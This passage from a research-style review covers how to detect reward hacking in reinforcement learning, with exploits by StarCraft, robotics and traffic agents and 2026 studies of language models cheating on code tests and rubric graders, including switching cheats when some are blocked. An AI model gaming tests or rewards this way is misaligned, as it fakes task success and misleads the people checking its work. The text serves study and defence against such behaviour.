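The chart has to cover all of training. Pan and colleagues compared rewards with true performance over 30 episodes at a time and found a positive correlation in most of their tests, including ones where agents went on to exploit the reward. Better episodes can earn more reward on average even when the highest returns come from an exploit.

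The win rate can also be measured wrongly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns a simulated humanoid, describes two errors that don't shrink with more data. Random exploratory actions can produce outcomes that the policy would not produce without them, and if many simulators restart together, measurements may repeatedly sample the same part of the episode. SMAC's original tests avoided the first error by switching exploration off.

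### Replays, counters and patches

Some exploits, such as the StarCraft agents' escape from the battlefield, don't create a gap between return and win rate, so someone has to watch the agents play. Reviewing a few replays from each stage of training, some chosen at random and some with the highest returns, would probably reveal most exploits as conspicuous as that one.

Human judges can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues describe a project in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the only camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

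Automatic counts of suspect behaviour can cover the episodes that nobody watches. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for simulated cars, and the researchers checked the results for seven kinds of bad behaviour, such as collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They kept these checks out of the reward, so the cars had no incentive to get around them. For StarCraft, useful counts would include shield points regrown, steps spent near the edge of the map and battles that end because time runs out.

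Automatic detectors are less dependable. Pan and colleagues tested three on five tasks. Each detector compared the actions of an unknown policy with those of a policy that people had already approved, and flagged large differences. Random guessing would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 50 per cent of the time. The best results were close to 90 per cent, but every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

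After any repair, the whole set of tests has to be run again, because agents may move on to another exploit, as they may have done in StarCraft after the shield patch. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied this directly in language models that earned reward when their code passed a set of tests and could cheat in three ways. When the researchers blocked some of these ways, the models switched to those that remained. A correct reward suppressed the cheating, but the cheating returned quickly once the flawed reward was restored.

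### Rewards that suit only one learner

Repeated testing and repair creates a problem of its own, because the designer may end up with a reward that works only for the algorithm used in the tests. Booth and colleagues looked at how serious this is. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated:

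| Change | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A smaller test with 107 reward functions and four algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings within an hour. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, but 97 per cent of participants shaped it. 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most judged how good each situation was by itself, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

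Booth and colleagues counted participants as having overfitted if an earlier reward of theirs did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest arrangement, 15 met this definition. The definition is generous because it applies whichever algorithm the participant chose, and those who tried more rewards had more chances to meet it. The study also used only one game. The rank correlations are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this definition.

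This matters most for multi-agent benchmarks when researchers compare methods under a shared dense reward. If SMAC's designers did choose their reward with QMIX in mind, as Gupta and colleagues argued, a rival method could lose partly because the reward didn't suit it. Testing the reward with several algorithms and at several discount factors would reduce that risk.

### Whether stronger learners exploit more

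In 2022, Pan and colleagues tried to measure how exploitation changes with an agent's ability. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulations: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some cases the length of training, the precision of actions or the quality of observations.

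For five of the nine rewards, true performance fell as agents became more capable. For four of those five, it fell suddenly, when the agent switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with large networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast but prevented the stopped car from continuing its journey.

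Pan and colleagues built the rewards to be faulty, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often this happens. One of the five also depends on a debatable objective. Larger networks gave diabetic patients safer insulin treatment at a higher cost, which is a failure only for a patient who wants the cheapest care. Greater ability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, an agent rewarded for surviving without shooting flew further as its network grew, which earned it more points in the real game.

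More recent evidence comes from language models. It doesn't support a simple rule:

- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of three sizes to satisfy another model's checklist. About 39 per cent of the newly credited items were undeserved at first, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. Larger models also did better on an independent assessment.
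- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less exploitation in larger models that handle images and text. With the better reward and clean data, the rate was still 11.9 per cent at 32 billion parameters.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared models of seven or eight billion parameters after showing them examples of cheating. Two peaked at 80 to 90 per cent cheating, while a third stayed near zero.

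Size and training time are different kinds of strength, and the evidence is better for training time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which true reward first rose and then fell as a model moved further from its starting point. MA-Trace's StarCraft team showed the same pattern.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the strength of learners in a team and measure how much they exploit a dense reward. The language-model results may not carry over, because in self-play a stronger agent also faces a stronger opponent, which may block an exploit or make it rewarding for the first time.

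### What testing can miss

Some exploits appear only after long training. In hide-and-seek, seekers began to surf on boxes after 380 million episodes, which short trial runs would never have reached. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically choose a reward after short runs and then train for much longer, which leaves the reward untested in the later part of training. Extrapolating from a short run doesn't help much if behaviour changes as suddenly as it did in Pan and colleagues' traffic task.

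A small number of runs can also miss a rare exploit. If an exploit appears in none of 12 independent runs, it could still occur in up to 22 per cent of runs at the 95 per cent confidence level (0.78¹² is about 0.05). With three runs, the upper limit is 63 per cent.

Hand-written episodes contain only the tricks somebody thought of. They would have caught shield farming, since anyone who plays StarCraft knows that shields regrow, but they probably would not have included a seeker riding on a box. Such tests also use a fixed opponent or none, while in self-play the opponents keep changing. Researchers therefore have to keep running the counters and comparing return with win rate throughout the full training run, and save replays from every stage so that they can go back to the point where return and win rate diverged.
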